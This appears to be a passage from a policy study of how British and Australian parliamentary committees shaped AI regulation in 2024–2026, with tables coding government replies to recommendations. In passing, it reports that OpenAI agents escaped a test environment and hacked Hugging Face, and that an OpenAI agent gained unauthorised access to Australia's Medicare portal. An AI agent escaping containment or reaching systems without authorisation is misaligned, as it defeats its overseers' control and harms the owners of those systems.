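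| Commons science committee, governance of AI | May 2024 | Be ready to pass AI-specific laws | January 2025: agreed that such laws were needed; promised to consult | No bill and no timetable |
| Lords, AI and copyright | March 2026 | Protect licensing; make developers disclose training sources by law | May 2026: no longer preferred a broad copyright exception; offered best practice on disclosure | No plans to change copyright law |
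| Joint Committee on Human Rights | September 2026 | An AI bill, a single regulator and bans on some uses | November 2026: relied on existing regulators | No bill; international agreement to come first |
| Commons business committee, *Guardrails for growth* | November 2026 | Close ten gaps in the rules for AI safety | Due in mid-January 2027 | Prime Minister seeking four international principles |

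The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November 2026 and appeared six days late, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), written on 17 November, ten campaigners and academics complained to the Prime Minister that the reply had not appeared. The group's website dates the letter 1 December, which makes the reply look later than it was.

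The Commons science committee waited longest for its reply. It reported in May 2024, just before a general election, and the new government replied in January 2025.

### Agreement with existing policy

*Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) covers 36 conclusions and recommendations from the committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, and describes "work already underway" to make military AI safe and responsible. The Ministry of Defence had already published a policy paper on military AI with the words "safe" and "responsible" in its title, so it could easily agree that caution was needed. Ministers declined the committee's request to define autonomous weapons, which would have required a new decision.

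Much of the agreement required no new action from the government. As in 2018, the items also mix recommendations with conclusions, so the percentage accepted would mean little.

Two months later, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee received a similar answer to its report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to a summary by SCL, an association for technology lawyers, the committee thought fears about human extinction were exaggerated and worried more about cyber attacks, disinformation and terrorist content. But it could not rule out a catastrophe, partly because there were no early warning indicators, and it called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

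In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024), ministers agreed with the committee that large language models would bring change comparable to the invention of the internet, and gave this as the reason for choosing "a pro-innovation regulatory approach". They therefore used the committee's view of the technology's importance to justify the policy they already had. In November 2026 another committee still listed the absence of safety evidence before release as a gap in British rules.

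Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, complained mainly about copyright and competition. In a letter to the science secretary on 2 May 2024, quoted in the House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, she called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and accused it of "avoiding taking sides on a contentious topic".

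### A reversal under other pressure

In late 2024 the government consulted on letting AI developers train their models on copyright works unless the owners opted out, and said it preferred this option. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected it. The dispute led Parliament to require the government, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to report on its progress towards a solution. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) describes this history. The government published its report on 18 March 2026 and dropped its preference for the opt-out.

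The Communications and Digital Committee published its own report on AI and copyright in the same month. When the government replied on 15 May, the new chair, Baroness Keeley, said she was pleased that it had confirmed "what it set out in March". The government moved away from the opt-out mainly because of the creative industries' campaign and the new legal duty, although the reply alone makes the change look like a success for the inquiry. Officials must have written most of the government's report before the committee published, and the creative industries had already opposed the opt-out for more than a year. The committee may have made it harder for ministers to return to the opt-out.

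The reporting duty in the 2025 Act was legally binding, unlike a committee's deadline for a reply. On copyright, Parliament got more from amending a bill than from holding an inquiry.

The committee had less success with requests that others had not already won. Baroness Keeley wanted a legal requirement for large developers to be open about the sources they train on. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the government offered to develop "best practice" instead, which she thought would neither promote licensing nor allow enforcement. She also wanted ministers to rule out a new exception for commercial research. According to the law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, the government said it had no current plans to amend copyright law. Over two years, the government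 had gone from having no preferred option to preferring one the committee thought was wrong, and then back to having none.

### The promised AI bill

The reply that promised most came from the new Labour government in January 2025. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had written its report, *Governance of AI*, for whoever won the election. It wanted the government to be ready to introduce AI-specific legislation, and it was concerned that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, might struggle to get access to models before their release because it had no power to compel companies. An article on the report, *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, describes this concern and the committee's twelve "challenges" for AI governance, which extended well beyond frontier AI to subjects such as biased training data.

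The government agreed that AI-specific legislation was required. It said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The law firm Wiggin quotes the government as calling the legislation "highly targeted" and saying it would cover only a "handful of companies". The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, meaning an Act of Parliament would define its role. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the consultation in spring 2025, based on a government paper published a few days after the reply.

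The committee deserves little credit for the promise, because Labour had already committed in its 2024 manifesto to legislating for the most powerful models. The previous government had defended its existing approach when the Lords made a similar request in early 2024. The election explains the different answer much better than the committee's work does.

### One recommendation on the five-point scale

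The committee's request on legislation gets a different result at each stage of Russell and Benton's method. The committee asked the government to be ready to introduce AI-specific legislation and to keep its current approach under review. The government replied that it would legislate after consulting. This went further than the request, so most coders would choose "accepted", the top of the scale. A strict coder might choose "partly accepted", because the promised law would cover a few companies, while the committee's twelve challenges were much broader.

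The size of the change is harder to code. The recommendation as worded asks for a small change, because being ready to legislate requires almost nothing of the government, but the law that the government promised would be a large one. Russell and Benton's implementation rate is 61% for small changes and 21% for large ones, so a coder would expect the government to implement the recommendation only if they followed its wording.

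The two readings also give different results for implementation. On the literal reading, the recommendation drops out of the calculation because nobody can observe whether a government is "ready". On the other reading, the government had not implemented it by December 2026, almost two years after the reply, because there was still no bill. That would put it among the roughly 16% of fully accepted recommendations that Russell and Benton did not find even partly implemented.

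The coding also depends on the date of the reply. If the government had answered the same recommendation in February 2026, a coder would probably have chosen "partly rejected", based on what the AI minister told Parliament that month. By September 2026, the right code would have been "neither accepted nor rejected".

### How the promise lapsed

The government had not held the consultation by the end of spring 2025. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee of rumours that the government had postponed it to the following year, and described the government's public position as "uncritical and deregulatory". Ministers had put growth first. In the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published three days after the reply to the science committee, the Prime Minister called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation".

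Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the fullest explanation on 25 February 2026, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He described an approach that had little need for a bill, but did not announce that the government had dropped it.

Narayan compared AI to statistical methods, as a general-purpose tool, and said that governments regulate better when they start from specific harms. Existing laws on data protection, equality and online safety already applied to AI, and regulators mostly checked compliance after a product's release. Before release, the government relied on AISI, which worked with the developers. Narayan called AISI's access to unreleased models "unparalleled globally" and had seen "no reason to suggest" that its institutional design needed reform to improve that access, though he would keep the question under review. His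 department had promised such a reform thirteen months earlier.

There is a reasonable case for this position, because companies might share less with an institute that could use the information against them. Even the January 2025 promise was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, according to SCL, and did not mention compulsion. But voluntary access is most likely to fail when it matters most, such as when a developer is rushing to release a model that might do badly in tests.

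Narayan, who had just returned from an AI summit in India, also said the international conversation had moved from the abstract, long-term risks discussed at Bletchley Park in 2023 to people's daily experience, including child safety. This shift removed much of the purpose of the promised bill, which was about the most powerful models. Five months later, incidents involving frontier AI put the bill back on the agenda.

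In 2023 the science committee asked for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation, and in 2024 it welcomed the government's work on one and wanted ministers to publish it. At the same hearing, Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the committee, asked Narayan whether the analysis was complete. He replied that he had not seen "a single look" at where the gaps were. The government had instead checked particular areas and found that some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and it was seeking powers in another bill to bring them under it. When Onwurah asked whether every regulator had reviewed its own gaps, Narayan could not speak for those outside his department.

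This division of responsibility probably contributed to the delay, because a cross-sector law needs a minister who can answer for every sector. The minister for AI told the committee that each department was responsible for its own standards and that another minister was in charge of AI in public services.

### A new Prime Minister

The promise had lapsed several months before Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. Burnham kept Narayan as AI minister, gave him a seat at Cabinet meetings and moved his job to the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took this continuity as a sign that its evidence was still relevant. Keeping Narayan also meant that he, having seen no need for legislation in February, would help decide whether it was needed now.

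By then events had weakened the case for relying on voluntary cooperation. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter of 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan which rules required companies to report such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough. Twelve days later, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation.

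Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne on 23 September that the government was examining how its institutions and rules needed to respond, while "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He enclosed his own newspaper article setting out the government's approach, and confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. This is open consideration, since the reply rules out no option but does not commit the government to any. It was still more open than his answer in February, when he saw no reason for change.

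It also seems to have accurately described the government's thinking. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A week later Byrne said that senior officials had admitted to his committee that the government had still not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

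The human rights committee's report therefore arrived while the policy was unsettled, which ought to be a good moment for an inquiry. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), it made 20 recommendations. Most of them depended on a new law. The committee wanted duties on AI developers as well as on organisations using AI, prior approval for high-risk systems, and a ban on uses incompatible with human rights, after a public consultation on the details. A single statutory body would set codes of practice and punish breaches. The Joint Committee on Human Rights sets out these proposals in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), where it also argues that low-risk systems should face lighter requirements.

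The government's reply of 20 November emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, Business Quarter reported. This amounts to a refusal to create a single regulator, which Narayan had already given the committee in person in February. The bill remained an open question until 30 November, when Prime Minister Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that agreement on common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the November 2027 summit of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair next year.

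Waiting for other countries makes some sense for Britain. As the business committee acknowledged, most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies beyond British jurisdiction. A British law that the companies disliked might lead them to delay releases in Britain without making the models any safer. But Britain could still set conditions for models sold there, and a working law would give other governments something to copy. The business committee wanted both domestic legislation and an international convention because it thought neither was sufficient alone.

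If the bill waits for the summit, it will come, at the earliest, almost three years after the promise to consult on one "shortly". Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner because AI is developing so quickly, but the government has not set a date for domestic legislation.

### Frontier-safety requests and the rest

Two days before the government answered the human rights committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which it concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. AISI was a recognised centre of expertise, but voluntary cooperation did not guarantee it access to new models, reports of incidents, or action when its assessment differed from a company's. Several of the ten gaps the business committee identified match requests that other committees had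 been making since 2024.

| Request | Who raised it | What the government said | Legal power over frontier developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release | Science committee, 2024; business committee, 2026 | Promised a statutory AISI in 2025; saw no need in February 2026; now offers companies independent evaluation | None |
| Safety tests or evidence before release | Lords, 2024; business committee, 2026 | Relied on AISI's voluntary testing | None |
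| Reporting of incidents | Science committee's chair and business committee, 2026 | Wants developers to report quickly, as an international principle | None specific to AI incidents |
| Power to halt a release | Human rights and business committees, 2026 | Wants people to be able to "step in" when AI goes wrong | None |

The government's separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make organisations that run essential services, data centres and managed IT services report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would help officials learn about an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, but it is different from requiring an AI developer to disclose that its own model had escaped from a test. The bill could be used to add further requirements later, but Burnham conceded that it did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

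In February, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block a system because of risks found during its development. His only example was the legal conditions for automated decisions about people. Those conditions govern how an organisation uses a system, so they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

None of the four requests has become law, but this is only limited evidence that the inquiries had no effect, because all four would be large changes. If each had Russell and Benton's 21% chance of success, and the government decided them independently, there would be a 39% chance that none succeeded. Because one bill could deliver all four, the decisions are linked, and the chance that none succeeded is higher than 39%. The government has also had only weeks to act on the 2026 reports.

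Requests on other subjects had more varied results. The government dropped the copyright opt-out and sought powers over chatbots, and Narayan told the human rights committee about a fund to help regulators build their expertise in AI. The government refused requests for a single regulator and a definition of autonomous weapons, and declined to make disclosure of training sources compulsory. Factors other than the committees could also explain the successes. Narayan said conversations across Parliament had helped identify the chatbot problem, and testimony from bereaved parents had been one reason the government moved fast.

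Whether a request succeeded seems to depend more on the action needed than on whether it concerned frontier AI. The chatbot change extended an Act that Ofcom already enforced. Frontier AI had no such Act or regulator, so every request for compulsion would have required creating both. Ministers were much more willing to provide money and attention. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

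The strongest case for a committee's influence on frontier safety rests on the four principles that Burnham set out on 30 November. He wanted people to stay in control of AI, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check how developers manage those risks, and AI to serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands. Byrne told him at the hearing that these echoed the principles in *Guardrails for growth*, published twelve days earlier. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript.

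There is overlap, especially on independent checks and incident reporting, but Burnham gave a different account of where the principles came from. He credited AISI, conversations with other leaders, and the AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. AISI had written to him the day before, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In September, before the business committee opened its inquiry, he had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

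The business committee could still have had some effect. It took its first evidence on 13 October, from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then heard from the companies, and then from AISI and government officials. It agreed its report four weeks later. Officials preparing the Prime Minister for a hearing with Byrne had good reason to read the report. Hearings also give governments a deadline for having something to say, and Burnham said it had felt right to start this conversation in front of the Liaison Committee. Such a deadline would explain the timing of the announcement better than its content.

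At the hearing, Byrne pressed Burnham on the weakness of principles with no law behind them. He noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would go along with the Prime Minister's plans. Burnham replied that the companies were also worried about the lack of guardrails. For now, the government is asking them to be transparent and offering AISI's help.

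The business committee has kept its inquiry open and says it will track its recommendations and the government's commitments. The first test will be the government's reply, due in mid-January. If the government again refers to a "full range of potential interventions", the committee's request for powers over frontier developers will have made no progress since September, but if it refuses statutory access to models, the committee will at least know which of its arguments was rejected.

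## Australia's AI inquiries before and after the Medicare breach

The Australian government moved towards an AI law while the British government backed away from one. On 1 April 2026 it told parliament that it would rely on existing laws and that its new AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator. On 10 November the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. Between those dates, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. Parliament also started a second AI inquiry, and the government ran its own review.

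Albanese was Prime Minister throughout, so a change of government cannot explain the shift in Australia, though it explains much of what happened in Britain. But anything else that changed in those seven months could have caused the shift.

### The Senate inquiry of 2024

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence reported in November 2024, eight months after it began. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) made 13 recommendations, and the main one was a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The government had just consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI (Minister for Industry and Science, 2024), and the committee took the idea from one of the options in the consultation paper. The committee also wanted the law to name general-purpose models explicitly, which would have brought frontier AI under it.

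The opposition's members, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. Their *Dissenting report* called for AI policy that protects national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers. The main report therefore lacked the cross-party agreement that Monk associated with government acceptance.

The government replied to the committee after about 16 months, more than a year past the three-month limit for Senate reports. An election in 2025 accounts for part of the delay. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also had to consult 21 other agencies, and the government announced its policy in a National AI Plan, published in December 2025, before it replied.

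The Australian Government (2026) answered the 13 recommendations by theme, in seven parts, each headed by the numbers of the recommendations it covers. The part on safety and regulation covers seven of them, and some recommendations come up in two or three parts. None gets a clear yes or no, so the table gives inferred answers, using Russell and Benton's scale.

| No. | What the committee asked for | Size of change | What the government replied | Rating |
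|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new law on high-risk uses of AI | Large | Existing laws remain the foundation | Implicitly rejected |
| 2 | A definition of high-risk AI in that law, based on principles | Large | No such law or definition | Implicitly rejected |
| 3 | General-purpose models on the law's high-risk list | Large | The AI Safety Institute will test frontier models but not regulate | Implicitly rejected |
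| 4 | Continue to increase support for Australian AI | None | Listed existing grants and a new funding round | Implicitly accepted |
| 5 | Count AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk | Medium | No such definition; reviews of workplace law | Implicitly rejected |
| 6 | Extend work health and safety law to AI | Medium | A review is considering the question | Neither |
| 7 | Consult workers and employers on further rules | Small | Talks with unions and business continue | Implicitly accepted |
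| 8 | Continue to consult creative workers | None | Consultation continues | Implicitly accepted |
| 9 | Make developers disclose and pay for copyright works used in training | Large | Ruled out a copyright exception; silent on disclosure | Neither |
| 10 | Consult urgently on paying creators for AI outputs | Small | Consulted on licensing for AI training | Partly accepted |
| 11 | Give people a right to information about automated decisions | Medium | Considering it; a narrower rule starts in December 2026 | Partly accepted |
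| 12 | Carry out an earlier inquiry's advice on automated decisions in government | None | Developing a legal framework; silent on a monitoring body | Partly accepted |
| 13 | Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure | Small | Developing voluntary principles for data centres | Partly accepted |

On these ratings the government accepted seven of the 13 recommendations (54%) at least in part, above the 40% that Russell and Benton found in Britain. Other methods give lower rates for the same reply. The government explicitly accepted none of the recommendations. Under Monk's rules, which exclude anything already under way but count anything still under consideration as a success, about four would succeed (6, 10, 11 and 13), or 31%. Aldons would discard numbers 4 and 8 as "soft" and find five acceptances among the remaining 11, just under the half needed for a report to count as effective.

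The government at least partly accepted all six recommendations that asked for a small change or none, but only one of the seven that asked for more. Another coder might rate the size of some changes differently, especially after reading the government's reply, since a request looks smaller once a government has granted it. Reclassifying one or two recommendations would not alter the pattern, because the government granted none of the four requests for a large change.

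Much of the accepted work also predates the report. Recommendation 12 repeats advice that the government had already accepted from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The narrower rule mentioned under recommendation 11, which makes organisations describe automated decisions in their privacy policies, comes from an Act passed in the same year as the report, too soon for the committee to have prompted it. The reply lists no policy that the government adopted because of the inquiry.

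The government went further on two subjects soon after its April reply. In July 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, it promised to make large data centres underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, where in April it had offered only voluntary principles. It also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. A researcher who stopped at the April reply would miss both changes. The committee may have kept attention on both subjects, but the creative industries and the communities near data centres had their own reasons to press the government, and the July announcement did not mention the inquiry.

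Another committee, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, examined AI in the public service. The Department of the House of Representatives' *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* (2025) announced its report in March 2025. That November the government published an AI plan for the whole public service. The government would probably have written such a plan without the report, because it was already building a shared AI platform for its staff, though the timing is consistent with the report having influenced the plan.

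### The second inquiry and the breach

Both Houses of parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 and gave it a little over three months to report. Jo Briskey, a government MP, and Jonno Duniam, an opposition senator, co-chaired it. *From patchwork to playbook*, a law-firm briefing (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), pointed out that businesses already faced many AI inquiries and standards.

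In June an OpenAI agent had already gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. Parliament did not know this when it created the committee, because OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The breach therefore did not prompt the inquiry, but it soon became one of the inquiry's main subjects.

| Date (2026) | Event |
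|---|---|
| 1 April | The government replies to the Senate committee |
| June | An OpenAI agent gains access to the Medicare portal |
| July | Albanese announces legislated AI standards and an Office of AI; ministers list their AI safety priorities |
| 20 August | Parliament sets up the Joint Select Committee |
| September | The breach becomes public; the government orders a rapid review |
| 29 September | News of OpenAI's apology and its new Australian task force |
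| Early October | OpenAI and Anthropic give evidence to the committee |
| 12 October | The committee sends Albanese a letter of early advice |
| 10 November | Albanese announces the regulator and accepts all 18 of the review's recommendations |
| 24 November | Press reports of the committee's final report, with more than 40 recommendations |

### Where the regulator came from

Under the November proposal, a new law would set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep security controls in place from development to deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model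 security obligations* reported that companies would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

The breach, the committee's letter, the government's rapid review, or a decision already under way could explain the proposal. One way to compare these explanations is to check which parts of the proposal appear in earlier documents. The table covers the July announcement, the letter as the news agencies described it, and the review's executive summary and reported recommendations.

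| Part of the November proposal | July plan | Committee's October letter | Rapid review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator for frontier AI companies | None | None reported | None in the summary, though it calls for stronger regulation |
| Independent evaluation of models | None | Independent experts inside AI companies; early access for security agencies | Staff exchanges and technical cooperation with companies |
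| Rapid notification of incidents | None | The experts would report incidents | Consider mandatory, time-bound reporting |
| Penalties | None specified | None reported | Consider criminal penalties for the worst non-compliance |
| New legislation | Standards for data centres and AI training, early in 2027 | Conditions on companies that train models in Australia | "Meaningful consequences" for harmful conduct |

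The government was preparing a bill before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explained in August that the new Office of AI was to coordinate the design of the AI standards. In July Albanese said the aim was to shape the future rather than let AI "shape us", and in November he used nearly the same slogan, to "shape AI rather than AI shape us". The new regulator's job was to enforce the legislated AI standards, an approach the government had chosen four months earlier.

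But the July plan was mostly about electricity, water, planning and copyright. Its one promise on safety was a set of consumer priorities, which Australian Government ministers published shortly afterwards. The legal scholar Henry Fraser listed five:

- a duty of care for digital services
- a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety at work
- consumer risks such as surveillance pricing
- a framework for automated decisions in government

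None of these would bind a company specifically for building frontier models. Officials may have been drafting something stronger in private, as in the invented example of the accident rule, but only drafts from July and August could settle that. On the public record, the decision already under way explains why the government had a law to which it could add a regulator, but not why it chose to add one.

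The breach is a much better explanation for the gap. The Associated Press described the regulator as a response to it in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (*The New Indian Express*, 2026), and White gave the same account. The duty to promptly notify the government addresses the most obvious failure, OpenAI's silence from June to September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) found in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. The department played down the immediate damage and called the episode a "galvanising opportunity" to close gaps in the country's preparations.

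The breach was also one of several incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic later revealed comparable cases outside Australia, which PM&C took as a sign that more would follow. Independent evaluation of models and security controls throughout development go well beyond what one would expect from a late phone call about a statistics website alone. They look more like a response to the incidents as a whole, of which the Medicare case was the local example.

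The breach embarrassed the government as well as OpenAI. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports emails and texts that point to delays and worries in Canberra. PM&C found that agencies had been unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, and so had not considered its wider implications early enough. This embarrassment gave the government a reason to announce a large response.

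### The rapid review

The review is the weakest of the four as an independent cause of government action, because the government was advising itself. PM&C worked on it with Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, and with the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and the government's cyber security and signals intelligence officials (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The Office of AI was designing the standards at the same time. The government announced the regulator and the review's recommendations on the same day, so officials probably prepared them together.

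The government also accepted all 18 recommendations, but several require little new action. The first is to strengthen its exchanges with AI developers and explore secondments. The second is to "continue to encourage" companies to set up research and training in Australia, a kind of recommendation Aldons would have excluded. The third is to consider mandatory reporting, which the government could do without introducing it, and the fourth is to explore options for supporting timely reports. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date.

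The government's own proposal on reporting went further than the advice it accepted. The review recommended that the government consider a reporting duty, and Albanese announced one the same day. The review's wording is therefore unlikely to have persuaded him, although the work behind it may well have. Officials had spent about seven weeks examining what had gone wrong and what other countries required of AI companies.

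British ministers were just as receptive to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which they had commissioned themselves. It is a poor comparison for parliamentary committees because its authors work for the Prime Minister.

### The committee's part in the decision

The Joint Select Committee asked for some of the same things the government later proposed. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted an immediate review of the protections on government data, and it wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarizes the letter containing these requests.

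The closest match is between the committee's embedded experts and the government's independent evaluation. An expert inside a company can see work in progress, including the unreleased experiments in which the Medicare incident was probably missed, whereas an evaluator usually tests the model the company hands over. If the government drew on the letter here, it chose a milder version of the committee's idea.

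Neither Xinhua nor the Australian Associated Press (AAP) mentioned a regulator in its report on the letter. The letter ran to more than six pages, so a short news report could have left out a demand for a new regulator, but such a demand would normally have been the headline. The government announced its regulator 29 days later, which is a short time to adopt someone else's idea, settle the powers and penalties and get Cabinet to agree.

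The committee's hearings may have mattered more than the letter. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that in early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and described new internal controls. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, so ministers then knew that the company at the centre of the affair would not publicly oppose a reporting duty. But OpenAI had already apologised and promised an Australian task force a week earlier, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), so the hearing probably drew out a concession that the company was ready to make.

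The committee could also have influenced the government without asking for anything. The government knew that a cross-party report was due by 30 November and would deal with the breach. Announcing a regulator on 10 November let Albanese act before the committee reported, when he might otherwise have had to respond to its report. The dates are consistent with this explanation, known as anticipated reactions, but equally consistent with a government hurrying to respond to the breach.

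The evidence suggests that the breach was the main reason Australia proposed a regulator in 2026, and that the planned standards let it move quickly. The committee probably affected the timing or the details, if anything. A rough comparison with Britain supports this. Both governments knew about the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents abroad, but Australia also had the breach of a national health service's website. British committees had asked more often and more explicitly for legal powers over frontier developers, yet Britain still has no bill. The countries differ in many other ways, including how much each hopes to gain from hosting AI companies, so the comparison is supporting evidence at best.

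Parliament has not yet passed the law that would create the regulator. The British promise of January 2025 sounded just as definite as this proposal.

### A recommendation that arrived after the decision

The committee's final report called for an AI Safety Regulator, which the Prime Minister had already announced. The committee acknowledged this, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government will presumably agree with the recommendation when it replies. A count of replies would then show a large change accepted and later fully implemented, although the decision came two weeks before the report. Applying Monk's rule would avoid this mistake, because the government was acting before publication, and in this case the dates are public.

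A similar problem affects copyright. In October the committee asked the government to give creators control over their material and make sure they are paid. Albanese had promised control in July, before the committee existed, so only the demand for payment was new. The final report also recommends a mechanism for enforcing payment, with penalties for companies that do not comply.

That request and the others the government has not yet agreed to will be the better test of the inquiry's influence. The committee wants a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, an idea it had already raised in October, and wants employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools. In 2024 the Senate committee asked for payment to creators and consultation with workers, so the government will be answering some of these requests for the second time in under two years.

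The report makes more than 40 recommendations, which is a lot for a government to act on and over three times the dozen that Monk thought sensible. At least one, to help organisations and especially small businesses benefit from AI, is so broad that a department could claim to be doing it already. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the report a solid start, provided the government acts on it.

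### The letter that the Prime Minister's office marked up

The Prime Minister's office checked a copy of the committee's October letter before the committee sent it. AAP, which saw the marked-up copy, reported in The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) that a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. The independent senator David Pocock complained that the adviser had vetted the recommendations. He also worried that the committee's chair had had no time to consider changes, and that the government was using the committee for a political purpose.

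Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was still working independently. Briskey praised the cooperation between government, opposition and crossbench members, and told reporters that the committee had reached consensus on the letter, though not all members agreed with the overall approach. Both accounts can be partly true, because members can reach their own agreement on a text and still let the government see it first.

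AAP did not list the adviser's suggestions or report whether the committee adopted any. If there was no time to consider changes, the letter may have gone out much as the committee wrote it, and the government would have had early warning of the advice without controlling it. But the word "fine" suggests that the adviser was checking what the government would accept.

Pre-clearance of this kind can raise an acceptance rate without changing what the government does. Suppose a committee drafts 20 recommendations, and the government would accept eight of them, or 40%. An adviser objects to six of the other 12, and the committee drops them. The government now accepts eight of 14, or 57%. The adviser then suggests four measures that ministers already plan to announce, and the committee adds them. The government accepts 12 of 18, or 67%, but takes the same actions it would have taken without an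 inquiry.

| Stage | Recommendations | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's own draft | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| After dropping six that the government opposes | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| After adding four that the government has already planned | 18 | 12 | 67% |

The usual safeguards would not catch this. Tracking recommendations through to implementation would make the committee look even more effective, because the four planned measures will go ahead. Coding the size of change would not help, because the plans are still private. The government could also omit the "already doing" reply and present the measures as a response to the committee. Pre-clearance produces the same false success as the secretly drafted accident rule, except that here the government itself would have put the recommendation in the report.

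Early contact with ministers can also increase a committee's real influence. If an adviser warns that the government will refuse to place experts in every AI company but might agree to the largest three, the committee can rewrite its request and get the government to do something it would not otherwise have done. The adviser's notes increase the committee's influence only if they lead the government to do more, not if they merely lead the committee to ask for less.

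Researchers usually cannot tell which of an adviser's suggestions a committee took, because drafts stay private. But AAP has seen a marked-up draft of the October letter, so a copy exists outside the Prime Minister's office. Comparing that draft with the letter Albanese received would show which suggestions the committee took, and comparing both with the November proposal would show whether anything the adviser had approved as "fine" became government policy.

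## Evidence from the United States Congress

The Australian case involved only one breach and one letter, so nobody could say what the government would have done without its committee. American researchers have tried to address this problem by comparing thousands of cases in which Congress held a hearing with similar cases in which it did not. Their data end in 2012 and concern federal agencies and presidents, so they bear only indirectly on AI, but they provide the best available estimate of how much difference a hearing makes.

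### Why researchers cannot count acceptance

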